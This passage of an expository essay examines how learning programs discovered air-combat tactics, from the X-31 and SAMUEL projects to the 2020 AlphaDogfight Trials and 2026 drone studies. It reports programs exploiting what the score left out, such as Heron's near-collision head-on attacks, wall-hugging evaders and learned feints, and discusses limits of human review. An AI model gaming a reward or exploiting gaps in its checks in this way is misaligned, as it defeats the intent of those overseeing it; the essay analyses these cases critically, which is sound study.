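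The classifier system had more freedom in its search than Carter's optimisation program. Carter set the starting and end conditions of a manoeuvre, and his program looked for the fastest way to fly between them. It could find a better way to turn round, but he had already chosen turning round as the task. The classifier system had to discover which manoeuvres were worth flying against an opponent as well as how to fly them.

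In early results, the manoeuvres the program found allowed the simulated X-31 to exploit its post-stall abilities against a conventional fighter, and fighter test pilots evaluated them favourably. Their opinion is useful evidence because they knew the existing tactics and had no stake in the program's score, but they were judging simulated fights. A win over a conventional fighter also does not show how much the new tactics contributed, because the X-31 could do things its opponent could not. The right comparison for measuring that contribution would be a simulated X-31 restricted to ordinary tactics.

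### An opponent that also learns

The pilots' one objection was that the opponent's strategy never changed. A program that fights the same opponent thousands of times can learn to exploit one of that opponent's habits. If the opponent always dives when the X-31 pitches up, the program may learn to rely on the dive. A human who lost that way would probably try something else the next time. Training against one fixed target was enough for KataGo's attackers, but pilots need tactics that work against opponents they have not fought before.

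Smith and colleagues responded with *two-sided learning*, in which both aircraft use a classifier system and adapt to each other. This resembles self-play, except that each side can develop its own rules. They report that both aircraft developed "objectively interesting strategies", a weaker claim than saying the strategies were better than the earlier ones, and they explain why a stronger claim would be difficult to support.

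The difficulty is the *red queen effect*, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. When both sides adapt, the win rate stops measuring progress. Suppose Blue wins half its fights against Red after 100 rounds of learning, and still wins half after 200. Both may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. They may also be repeating the same tactics, with each side dropping a tactic once the other learns to counter it and rediscovering it after the other forgets the counter.

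Researchers were already working on the measurement problem. The online reading list *pursuit-evasion games* describes Cliff and Miller's *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995) as being about how to recognise progress without an external standard. One practical remedy is to save old opponents and test new versions against them. If the Blue of round 200 wins 90% of its fights against the Red of round 100, it has very probably improved. If it wins only 30%, it has lost the ability to counter tactics it could once match.

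Saved opponents are a narrow test because they all come from the same training. KataGo passed such a test and still lost to new attackers. Two-sided learning therefore only partly answered the pilots' objection. Removing the fixed opponent also removed the fixed standard that had made earlier results easy to interpret, which increased the need for judges from outside the training.

### SAMUEL and the use of rough simulations

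The US Naval Research Laboratory had already built a learning system with readable rules. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) trained a program, SAMUEL, to steer a simulated aircraft away from a missile. The missile starts out faster than the aircraft but cannot turn as tightly. It loses speed as it manoeuvres and falls out of the sky if it becomes too slow. A good plan makes the missile lose its speed, but SAMUEL begins with no model of the missile and has to learn this from experience.

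At each step SAMUEL receives six readings, such as the missile's distance and speed, and chooses one of nine turning rates. It gets a score only at the end, which is 1,000 if the aircraft escapes, or ten times the number of seconds the aircraft lasted if the missile hits. Its genetic algorithm breeds plans, each a complete set of rules, and crossover exchanges rules between them.

People can read the rules directly. One rule sets the turn to 90 degrees when the aircraft is turning at up to 45 degrees per step, the missile appeared between 4 and 14 seconds ago, and the missile's distance, heading and speed fall within stated ranges. The rule's strength is 750, which is roughly the predicted score when SAMUEL uses it. Schultz and Grefenstette explain in their 1992 conference paper, *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, that SAMUEL updates a rule's strength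 by subtracting a fraction of the old strength and adding the same fraction of the new score. If the fraction were a tenth, an escape would raise the strength from 750 to 775, and a hit after 12 seconds would instead lower it to 687.

Grefenstette and colleagues chose this format partly because it makes the learned knowledge easier to explain and pass on to human operators. They also hoped that a second program could work out why some rules succeed. But the rules do not show exactly what the aircraft will do, so a reviewer would also have to watch it fly. When the best-matching rules disagree, SAMUEL picks among their actions at random, favouring the stronger ones. If no rule matches fully, it uses those that match on the most conditions.

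Watching would also help because the score can be higher for a plan that never escapes. For example, a plan that always lasts the full 20 seconds without escaping earns 200 points. A plan that escapes 15% of the time and otherwise loses the aircraft after one second averages 158.5, so the learning process would steer towards the first plan. This example is hypothetical, and a plan that escapes often will easily outscore both. But a reviewer who looked only at average scores early in training could mistake longer survival for progress towards escape.

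The Navy researchers kept the learning in simulation because experiments on real systems can be costly or dangerous and a simulation can run faster than real time. Schultz and Grefenstette write that they designed the learning algorithm for simulations of limited fidelity. Earlier experiments suggested that learned behaviour might carry over to the real world if the simulation was noisier and more varied. This reasoning is sensible, because a plan that depends on knowing the missile's exact speed will fail when the readings are noisy, so it is less likely to survive the competition between plans.

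Noise protects against errors in quantities that the simulation already contains, but not against things it leaves out, such as a second missile or a missile that better predicts where the aircraft will go. SAMUEL's designers were still investigating how well its behaviours would work in real environments when they published the 1992 paper.

### RAND's missions against air defences

The X-31 and SAMUEL projects dealt with individual manoeuvres. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied reinforcement learning to planning whole missions. They built a prototype to help develop and evaluate "concepts of operations", which describe how a force intends to carry out a type of mission. The prototype connected open-source deep learning software to AFSIM, a standard combat simulation in the US Department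 of Defense.

The missions were highly simplified versions of the suppression of enemy air defences, in which aircraft destroy or disable surface-to-air missile sites so that other aircraft can operate nearby. A strike aircraft attacks a site while jammers interfere with its radar or decoys give it false targets.

Plain reinforcement learning proved inefficient and prone to "learning collapse", in which a policy that had been improving suddenly gets worse. Collapse can feed itself, because a policy that starts to behave badly also generates the experience from which it learns next. Zhang and colleagues considered *proximal policy optimization*, a method that restrains the size of each update, a step in the right direction. In its usual form, the method compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one:

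r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Moving r beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the algorithm's objective. If the old policy jammed the radar in 10% of similar situations and this worked well, raising the figure above 12% in one round of updates brings no further gain. An unusual tactic can still become dominant, but only if it keeps scoring well over many rounds.

In the simulations, the trained aircraft learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of the effects that jammers or decoys had on the missile site. Air forces have combined strike aircraft with jammers for decades, so this was a rediscovery. Still, it shows that a program can discover cooperation through trial and error, which is a precondition for finding unfamiliar forms of it. Simulated teams learned more elaborate deceptions in 2025 and 2026.

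RAND's findings on reward functions bear more directly on unforeseen tactics. Zhang and colleagues warn that these functions can drastically change behaviour, often in unexpected ways, and must accurately capture risk and intent. Some invented numbers show how abruptly this can happen. A mission earns 10 points for destroying the missile site and loses c points for every aircraft shot down. A bold plan succeeds 90% of the time and loses 0.5 aircraft on average, while a cautious plan succeeds 70% of the time and loses 0.1. Their expected scores are

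bold: 9 − 0.5c
cautious: 7 − 0.1c

and the bold plan scores higher whenever c is below 5. A team that set c at 4 would get a program that recommends sacrificing aircraft, and a team that set it at 6 would get a careful one. Neither team might realise how close it was to the other result. Planners who saw the bold plan could object that they never meant to accept such losses, and the designers could then correct the number.

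Zhang and colleagues also found that few real missions have been flown against air defences, by the standards of machine learning, and that virtually all of them succeeded. A program trained on that record would have almost no failures to learn from. Simulation can supply them, but designers have to trade accuracy against speed, and it remained unclear how the computing time would grow for dozens of aircraft facing dozens of missile sites. The researchers expected trained algorithms to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and location of forces, but to have more difficulty with an enemy that changes its methods.

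### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The test pilots' complaint about the static opponent is good evidence that human review is useful, because the program's score came only from fights against that opponent and could not have revealed the problem. Reviewers can also notice dangers that the simulation leaves out. A post-stall turn leaves an aircraft slow, which matters little in a one-against-one simulation once the opponent is down, but a pilot would consider whether the opponent's wingman was close enough to attack.

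Review is less dependable when the reviewers lack relevant experience. Few pilots had flown beyond the stall, so an aerodynamic error in that part of a simulation could produce a manoeuvre that looked plausible to nearly everyone. Mission planners have a similar problem, because the shortage of failed missions that Zhang and colleagues describe also limits what people can learn. A second simulator built by a different team may expose some of these errors, but not if both teams made the same assumption.

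Reviewers can also reject good ideas. Suppose a program proposes 100 tactics, of which 20 would work in combat, and the reviewers approve 12 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 bad ones. The review helps, because three quarters of the approved tactics would work, compared with a fifth of the original set. But the reviewers have also rejected eight good tactics, and nobody will find out. Those eight probably include some of the most original, because experts judge a proposal partly by its resemblance to things they have seen succeed. Go experts might well have rejected move 37 for this reason.

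An armed force can usually accept the loss of a good tactic that reviewers wrongly reject, because pilots keep the tactics they already have, whereas a bad tactic that passes may kill them. Strictness does more harm if an enemy runs a similar search and is less cautious about the results. Because this review happens before a battle, reviewers can send a puzzling tactic for more tests against new opponents instead of discarding it.

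Pilots and planners may soon have more candidate tactics than they can watch. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Li and Castor (2026) tested whether other programs could help sort them. They used simulated two-against-two fights flown by autonomous agents for AIR, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA. They gave four kinds of prediction model 53 features of each fight, including distances, heights, speeds and remaining missiles, to predict the winner, tactical errors and novel game plans. One model predicted the winner correctly 87.8% of the time after a minute, and the most accurate model overall reached 91.7%.

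Reviewers could use such a model to find fights in which an aircraft won from a position that usually loses, since a valuable new tactic might appear there. The model could not replace the reviewers, because its overall accuracy of 91.7% means about one wrong prediction in every twelve fights, and the errors may well be concentrated among unfamiliar tactics. It also does not assess whether a commander would accept how a fight was won. Li and Castor propose further work that accounts for rules of engagement and acceptable risk.

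### When the learned policy flies the aircraft

SAMUEL's designers, Schultz and Grefenstette, presented it as a way to give autonomous vehicles their reactions, as well as to advise human operators. They described simulated aircraft, underwater vehicles and robots that had learned behaviours such as dogfighting and obstacle avoidance. The same rules could teach a pilot or control a vehicle, but human review provides very different protection in the two cases.

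A pilot who learns from a program adopts only a few of its manoeuvres. If the learned policy flies the aircraft itself, everything it learned is put into use, including how it behaves in situations that nobody examined. Even SAMUEL's small missile problem has over 25 million possible combinations of sensor readings, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need about 289 days of continuous work. SAMUEL's rules make the review easier because each covers many combinations, but a neural network has no such rules to read.

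Rejecting a single tactic is also harder when a neural network flies the aircraft. Pilots can leave a manoeuvre out of their training, but engineers have to either retrain the network, which may change its other tactics, or block the aircraft from carrying out the manoeuvre. There is also no pilot to decide that an approved manoeuvre is wrong for the present fight, for example because an airliner is nearby and the simulation never included one.

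Approval can also go out of date. Grefenstette and colleagues envisaged a system that keeps learning in simulation while its user periodically installs the latest plan in the target environment. A pilot who receives the new plan will notice that the advice has changed, but an aircraft will start to fly differently without that check, so the reviewers who approved the previous version will have to repeat their work before each update.

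Some of the safeguard remains, because test pilots can still watch a policy in simulated combat and refuse to approve it for flight if they find the kind of fault they found in the X-31 project. But they would be approving a policy after seeing only a sample of its behaviour, which may not include the tactic that matters. Zhang and colleagues thought that trust in such algorithms would require more exhaustive testing and fundamental advances in verifying them and guaranteeing their limits. They were writing about a planning aid whose recommendations a human planner could still reject.

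## The head-on gun attack in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020, programs flew whole simulated dogfights without a person choosing among their tactics. In the X-31 project, by contrast, test pilots could reject a bad idea before anyone flew it. The winning program beat seven rivals and then an experienced F-16 pilot, mostly by flying straight at its opponents and firing. Pilots are not allowed to use this attack in practice combat because it can easily end in a collision.

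The trials aimed to earn the respect of fighter pilots by showing that a program could quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). They prepared for the larger Air Combat Evolution programme, in which a program would fly the dogfight while a pilot on board supervised several aircraft.

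### The rules of the simulated fight

The eight teams ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, and each had less than a year to develop its program. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). At the first two events, the programs fought only opponents that the laboratory had written. The final took place over three days in August 2020. The programs fought the laboratory's opponents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third, the best four played a knockout tournament, and the champion fought a human pilot.

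Both sides flew a simulated F-16 armed only with a gun. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring in a paper on the Lockheed Martin entry. The simulator did not model bullets. It took health from an aircraft whenever that aircraft was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone, two degrees wide, that extended from the opponent's nose. The damage depended on the distance d in feet:

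damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The gun's damage rate was 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the gun did no damage. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero, either from gunfire or because it flew below a "hard deck" 1,000 feet up. A fight that lasted 300 seconds without a loser was a draw.

Each program received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset with displays intended to give him the same information, including an icon that showed the direction to the opponent when it was out of view. According to *AI Versus Ace*, the contest rules did not allow the models to learn during the tournament, whereas the pilot could change his tactics from one fight to the next.

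### Self-play, curriculum learning and reward shaping

A program that has just begun to train almost never keeps its aircraft's nose pointed within a degree of another aircraft, so it hardly ever scores. The laboratory faced this problem with the opponents it trained for the contest, and DeMay and colleagues describe three methods that help.

In their version of self-play, the newest policy fights frozen copies of earlier policies. The software estimates each copy's skill with the Elo system used to rank chess players, and picks skilled opponents more often. Once the new policy wins a large enough share of its fights, a copy of it is added to the stored opponents and training continues. Keeping old copies is also the remedy for the red queen effect that two-sided learning produced in the X-31 project.

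Curriculum learning starts with an easier task and approaches the real one in steps. A policy might first attack an aircraft that flies straight and level, like "Zombie", the laboratory's simplest opponent. Each time the policy reached the required win rate, the laboratory's software moved the task one step closer to the full contest.

Reward shaping led to the circling boat that Krakovna and colleagues describe, and DeMay and colleagues warn that it tends to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". It also narrows the search, because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. DeMay and colleagues thought a well-designed curriculum could make shaping unnecessary.

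Lockheed Martin's team did use reward shaping, which can require precautions. The team rewarded its program for closing in on an opponent from behind, but reduced this reward as the distance shrank, because a plain reward for closing would also have encouraged the program to rush past and end up in front.

The contest's own damage formula explains the head-on attack without any appeal to shaping, though the warning about shaping is sound. The formula depended on distance but not on the direction of the shot, so a second of fire at 1,000 feet counted for as much damage from in front of the opponent as from behind. Teams that wanted a program to favor attacks from behind, as pilots do, had to add that preference themselves.

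### Heron's attack and its record

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, built the winning program. Ben Bell, one of its engineers, said in a question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today that the team used only reinforcement learning. The program adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to adjust theirs about fifty times. Bell thought the slower rate made its flying smoother. It also meant the program had to line up a shot that would stay good for the next few seconds.

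At the start of a fight, the program turned towards its opponent, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid them from facing each other directly. Keeping that distance also protects pilots in combat, because one who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine.

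The gun's range and the aircraft's closing speed help explain why the passes were so close. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander named Price estimates that a pilot has about three seconds to use the gun in a head-on pass. If the aircraft cover the distance from 3,000 to 500 feet in that time, they are closing at about 830 feet per second, and at 500 feet they are 0.6 seconds from a collision. A turn at nine times the force of gravity, about the most an F-16 pilot can stand, moves an aircraft only about 50 feet sideways in 0.6 seconds, so if both aircraft turned away at 500 feet, they would pass roughly 100 feet apart. A program that keeps firing until the gun stops scoring at 500 feet therefore cannot also obey the 500-foot rule.

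The rules of practice combat already prohibited head-on gun attacks like Heron's, so the Center for Public Integrity goes too far in calling its game plan "unimaginable for human pilots". Price explains that the rule exists because of the high risk of a mid-air collision, and that most pilots therefore never form the habit of taking such shots. He adds that a human would be unlikely to succeed with one anyway. Pilots thus had good reasons for avoiding this attack, unlike Go players, who had rejected moves like move 37 without quite knowing why.

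Even so, it surprised people who had studied how pilots fight. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which came sixth, had interviewed fighter pilots and learned that the critical thing was to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its engineer Eric Squires, quoted by GTRI (2020), noted that Heron won by facing its opponents instead, and took this as a sign of how the program had learned on its own. His team's program had also learned behaviour that nobody had taught it, which he called a pleasant surprise. It is less clear whether Heron's engineers expected the attack before training, so the evidence that it was unforeseen comes mainly from the reactions of pilots and rival teams.

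The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's entry against other programs, so it won 93% of the fights that had a winner. The margin was smaller against the best opponents. DeMay and colleagues report scores of 17–2 in the semi-final against Aurora Flight Sciences and 16–4 in the final against Lockheed Martin. They credit Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

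The pilot, known only by his call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. He lost 5–0. Price counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the program and none by Banger. In the first four fights the program shot him down in the opening passes. According to The Next Web, Banger then said on the broadcast that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. In the fifth fight he turned away hard, at up to nine times the force of gravity, and dived to 13,000 feet, and for a while the program could not aim its gun at him. It then got behind him and shot him down.

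That last kill was conventional, so the program had other ways of winning. Five fights are still a small sample, and Banger could not spend weeks studying an opponent that never changed, as KataGo's attackers did. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base and let other pilots try to beat the programs, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Repeated attempts like these would give much better evidence of whether the attack has a counter than the 5–0 score does.

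### What the score left out

Pope and colleagues list only gunfire and the hard deck as ways to lose a fight. Neither they nor DeMay and colleagues mention a penalty for hitting the other aircraft, for passing too close to it or for flying through its wreckage. Under these published rules, a program faced no greater penalty for passing at 50 feet than at 2,000 feet.

The damage formula also rewarded a program for staying on course. If an aircraft flew straight at its opponent at a steady speed and aimed perfectly from 3,000 feet down to 500, it would do three quarters of its damage in the nearer half of that distance. The last 300 feet alone would account for about 23% of the total. A program that broke away at 800 feet would therefore do nearly a quarter less damage, and it would get no credit in the score for making a collision less likely.

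Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that Heron's program gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and minimising its own risk. If it estimated a 51% chance of a kill as the two aircraft approached each other on even terms, it would take that chance. He added that Heron could adjust the program to give more weight to its own safety.

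### Putting a price on a lost aircraft

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that adjustment. Suppose that a head-on attack has a 0.80 chance of killing the opponent and a 0.10 chance of losing the attacker's own aircraft. A tail chase, in which the attacker works its way round behind the opponent, has a 0.65 chance of a kill and a 0.02 chance of a loss. Let one lost aircraft cost as much as k kills. The expected scores are

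head-on: 0.80 − 0.10k
tail chase: 0.65 − 0.02k

The two scores are equal when 0.15 = 0.08k, or k = 1.875. The head-on attack scores higher below that value, and the tail chase scores higher above it. At k = 1, Bell's equal emphasis, the head-on attack scores 0.70 and the tail chase 0.63, so training would favour the head-on attack. At k = 3, the head-on attack scores 0.50 and the tail chase 0.59, so the same training method would favour the tail chase.

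Bell's remark about a 51% chance fits the same calculation. If a pass always ends with one of the two aircraft shot down, breaking off is worth zero, and a loss counts k times as much as a kill, then attacking is better than breaking off whenever the chance of a kill exceeds k / (1 + k). For k = 1 the threshold is 50%, so a program would accept a 51% chance. The threshold is 75% for k = 3 and about 91% for k = 10. A pilot who expects to die if shot down will want a chance far better than 51%.

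In this example, the tactic follows from the penalty for a loss. An engineer who knew the four probabilities could have worked out the choice of attack by hand, though not the individual turns. Prediction was hard in practice because nobody had those probabilities before training. Pilots based their estimates on human marksmanship, which would have put the chance of a kill in a head-on pass much lower.

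Raising k works only if the simulator registers the losses. Suppose that, of the 0.10 chance of losing the aircraft in a head-on attack, 0.04 comes from gunfire and 0.06 from collisions and debris, while all the losses in a tail chase come from gunfire. A simulator that ignores collisions will then train the program on

head-on: 0.80 − 0.04k
tail chase: 0.65 − 0.02k

and the head-on attack stays ahead until k reaches 7.5. A team that set k at 3 to make its program cautious would still get the head-on attack, with a measured score of 0.68 against 0.59. Its true score, with collisions included, would be 0.50. The designers would have chosen a sensible price and applied it to less than half of the danger.

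Adding the collision to the simulator is a better remedy than raising k further. A very high penalty for gunfire losses might eventually make the program avoid the opponent's nose, but it would also make the program overly cautious when there was no risk of a collision.

### Lockheed Martin's hierarchical agent

The runner-up, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, had more of its tactics built in. It was a *hierarchical agent*, in which one policy chose which of several others flew the aircraft. The team trained three flying policies separately and then froze them. A fourth policy, the selector, learned to switch between them up to ten times a second.

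One flying policy tried to reach the "control zone", a region behind the opponent from which a pilot can counter any defensive move. Fighter pilots helped the team design this policy's reward, which combined the angles between the aircraft, their distance, their closing speed and the height above the hard deck. Of the other two policies, both shooters, the aggressive one earned more for hits at close range, while the conservative one earned the same for a hit at any distance. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recorded fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

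Shaping the reward with extra penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low seems to have helped. The team tested one selector without these penalties, rewarding it only for hitting and penalizing it only for being hit. Over 300 test fights, it finished with 91 more wins than losses. Two later selectors with the same three flying policies and the extra penalties finished with 119 and 126 more wins than losses. The team had also changed the mix of starting positions, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

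The designers' guidance did not remove the head-on attack. Pope and colleagues explain that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including the front, because their reward did not depend on which side of the opponent they were on. One penalty discouraged PHANG-MAN from getting too close, but only in the control-zone policy and only when it was behind the opponent. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, with aggressive shots from head-on and from the side.

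In the final, PHANG-MAN met Heron's program, which used the same head-on attack but kept closing inside 800 feet, where PHANG-MAN usually broke off to get a better position for the next pass. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than Heron's program but fired them from longer range, so each did less damage. Most fights ended in the first exchange, which Heron's aircraft survived with little health left. When PHANG-MAN survived that exchange, it could generally gain the better position and keep it.

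Lockheed Martin did not design the program to break off early. Pope and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of training. Fights between the shooters often ended almost as soon as one scored, which left little to learn from, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. A single pass could then rarely finish an opponent, and a good position for the next pass was worth more than a few extra hits. In the contest, health was normal and there was often no next pass. The program also received no information about the opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more burst would win.

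PHANG-MAN's caution was thus unplanned, as Heron's aggression may have been, and Lockheed Martin lost the final because of it. Pope and colleagues suggest that this caution could make their program a trustworthy wingman where "self-preservation is paramount". Their own explanation gives little reason to rely on it, though they may be right. They trace the habit to an inflated health setting, which has nothing to do with collisions, so the habit could disappear when the team corrects the setting. A designer who wants a program to keep its distance would do better to include distance in the reward.

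### Precise aim, fearlessness or a simulator quirk

Commentators gave three main explanations for why the head-on attack worked. Justin Mock, an Air Force pilot who commented on the final, credited "superhuman aiming ability". Bell similarly said that both finalists did damage when nose to nose, and that Heron won many of the fights in which Lockheed Martin's nose was off by one degree.

Aim clearly mattered, because a pilot has about three seconds to judge range, lead and direction while avoiding the other aircraft, and a program with exact data can do this every time. But PHANG-MAN scored more shots and still lost 16–4, so accuracy alone did not decide the final. Heron's program also fired from closer range, where the formula gave each shot more weight.

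At 3,000 feet, the two-degree scoring cone was about 105 feet across, roughly three times the wingspan of an F-16, so either finalist could do damage while pointing well to one side of its target. At 500 feet, the cone was only about 17 feet across. Good aim therefore mattered most at close range, where a collision was also most likely.

Perfect information helped Heron's program aim. If noisy sensors cut the hypothetical head-on attack's chance of a kill from 0.80 to 0.60, the tail chase would score higher even with no penalty for losing an aircraft. Nobody has published how much noise Heron's program could have tolerated. Bell also acknowledged that the virtual-reality headset put Banger at a disadvantage, though Banger didn't have to endure the physical strain of his nine-g turns in the last fight.

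That strain is the basis of another skill-based explanation. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote after the match that whoever can fly longest at the aircraft's limits will win, and that humans had no chance. Price also admired the program's efficient use of speed and height and its immunity to the effects of heavy turns. These abilities could explain the long fifth fight, but they contributed less to the first four, which ended before endurance could matter.

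The second explanation is that the program had no fear of death. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that self-preservation instincts did not constrain it, and Price wrote that it would not "waste any brain cells on self-preservation" as the aircraft approached each other. This explains little, because no program fears death. PHANG-MAN didn't either, yet it broke off inside 800 feet. The two programs behaved differently because their training had rewarded different things.

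According to Bell, Heron's program gave equal weight to its own risk of being shot down, and Banger never got a valid shot at it. But the program had no incentive to avoid a collision. Banger began with standard manoeuvres, even though he was in no physical danger in his headset and had watched the program's earlier fights. Habit from years of practice under training rules explains this better than fear does.

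Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, raised the third possibility. He said in remarks quoted by The Next Web that the programs could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave them an advantage, and that there had been some peculiar behaviour in the fights. He also said that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". His caution carries some weight because he had good reason to present the result as a success.

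A program can exploit a simulator by using an error in the physics, such as a turn that no real F-16 could make, or by using something the simulator leaves out. There is no published evidence that Heron's attack depended on an error in the physics. The simulator used an established flight model that engineers generally regard as accurate, and according to DIGIT the program had to stay within what a human could do in an F-16. There is strong evidence that the attack exploited an omission, because it involved passing within 100 feet of another aircraft and the published rules attached no consequence to that.

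Lockheed Martin found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. At fifty decisions a second, these differences grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team rounded the inputs and outputs so that its policies would behave the same on both machines. Some results therefore depended on a hardware detail with no counterpart in a real fight, though this doesn't show that either program exploited the simulator.

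Both finalists learned to attack from the front, although their designers trained them very differently. This suggests that the tactic came from the scoring they shared rather than from a peculiarity of Heron's network. However, they also used the same simulator, so a fault in it could explain the tactic too. The programs were not fully independent either, because Lockheed Martin trained its program against imitations of its competitors.

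Engineers could separate the explanations by retraining Heron's program after each of three changes to the simulator. They could make collisions destroy both aircraft, add noise to the sensors, and replace the cone with bullets that take time to arrive. If the head-on attack disappeared only when collisions counted, the missing penalty was the main cause. If it disappeared with the noise or the bullets, the attack depended on perfect aim under ideal conditions. If it survived all three changes, it would be a good tactic that pilots had not developed because of the rules they train under.

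### Whether the attack was worth having

Judging by the trials, the head-on attack was valuable inside the simulator, where it beat programs and a pilot that had played no part in Heron's training. There is little evidence that it would be valuable elsewhere, because nobody tested a version of Heron's program that had to obey the 500-foot rule. The fifth fight suggests that such a version might still have won often, in which case the close passes would have added little. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* reports that when the wider programme later flew a real F-16 against another, with safety pilots aboard, the nose-to-nose passes came as close as 2,000 feet.

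The program did what its designers had asked, but its attack would have endangered a real aircraft. Engineers already know how to correct this kind of hazard, by modeling collisions and penalizing them, and the trials give no example of a danger that would remain after that correction. The trials do show that a contest can make the need for it easy to miss, because wins made the attack look effective and near misses did not count against it.

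The tactic also risked losing pilots' trust, which DARPA wanted the programs to earn and no simulator could measure. Pilots who watched the final quickly pointed out that Heron's flying would have broken their training rules, and Sandboxx News suggested the program might be too aggressive to make a reasonable wingman. Bell replied that something can frighten pilots and still be effective, and that trust comes from carrying out missions with a high rate of success. Both views have merit, but a pilot's fear of a 100-foot pass is partly knowledge about collisions, which the win rate Bell relied on did not include. Javorsek seems to have regarded the matter as open, listing "Safety/Novelty" as a single item among the remaining challenges in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021).

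How heavily a loss should count depends on the aircraft the program is flying. DARPA planned for a pilot to sit in the aircraft while the program fought, and k would then have to be far above 1.875. Simpson's point about recommendations that shift risk onto soldiers applies to that pilot, who would face the danger of a close pass without having chosen it. The political scientist Peter Singer suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that programs could instead fly sacrificial aircraft that draw fire away from human pilots. If such a drone costs a small fraction of the fighter it attacks, k may be well below 1. The head-on attack would then be the better choice even with every collision counted, as long as the wreckage did not fall on anyone else.

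## Feints and decoys learned by drones and simulated aircraft

Singer suggested a sacrificial aircraft that a planner would send to draw fire. In two studies from 2026, learning programs developed similar tactics without such instructions. In one, a small drone learned to feint while another drone tried to catch it in a net. In the other, one of two simulated fighters flew towards the enemy and drew fire while its partner attacked from the side. The researchers rewarded results such as catches and kills but wrote no rule for deceiving the opponent.

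### A pursuer and an evader trained together

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) wanted a drone that could remove an intruder from protected airspace without making it crash. Their pursuer carries a rigid circular net and catches the evader when the evader's centre comes close enough to the net. The two drones have identical performance. Each drone's policy sets its thrust and rotation rates a hundred times a second, based on the drone's velocity and orientation, the opponent's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. The policy has no record of earlier moments in the fight.

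The two policies trained at the same time, each against the latest version of the other, as in the two-sided learning of the X-31 project. The main terms of their rewards were

pursuer: +10 for a catch, −0.001 × distance at each step
evader: −10 for a catch, +0.001 × distance at each step

with the distance in metres. If the evader stays 5 metres away for a full ten-second fight of 1,000 steps, the distance term adds up to 5 points, or half a catch. Crashing or leaving the arena costs either drone 30 points, and touching the other drone's body costs 0.1 points per step. Neither drone earns anything when its opponent crashes, because the designers did not want the drones to learn to force each other down.

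An evader trained under these terms alone quickly learns to fly close to the walls, where the pursuer risks the 30-point penalty if it follows. Gavin and colleagues stopped this by adding a narrow zone along each wall in which only the evader loses points. The tactic achieved the evader's goal of avoiding capture, but the designers wanted agile flight in the middle of the arena. The added zone makes the exercise less realistic, since a real intruder could fly close to a building for the same reason.

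Training took about an hour and a half on one computer and covered some 230 days of simulated flight. The pursuer first learned to catch a clumsy evader, then the evader learned to escape, and then the pursuer found another way to catch it. This cycle repeated several times before the scores levelled off. Gavin and colleagues take the levelling as a sign that the policies were approaching a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own tactics. It is weak evidence, because scores can also stay level while both sides keep adapting to each other (the red queen effect).

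The trained evader climbed, dived and turned sharply. One figure shows it stopping suddenly and then feinting. The pursuer learned to turn its net to face the evader, although no reward term required this, and made catches while tilted by more than 45 degrees. It also caught the evader with either side of the net, so it did not have to turn round when the evader slipped behind it. The simulator's definition of a catch depended on distance from the net, not on which side the evader hit. The tactic is useful as long as the real net also works from both sides.

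### What the catch rates show

Gavin and colleagues compared the learned policies with simpler ones in two arenas, running 10,000 simulated fights for each pairing. One conventional pursuer, "pure pursuit", flies straight at the target, and the other uses a form of proportional navigation, a missile guidance method. The rule-based evader moves as if the pursuer and the walls repelled it. The table shows the share of fights in which the pursuer caught the evader.

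| Arena | Pursuer | Hovering target | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
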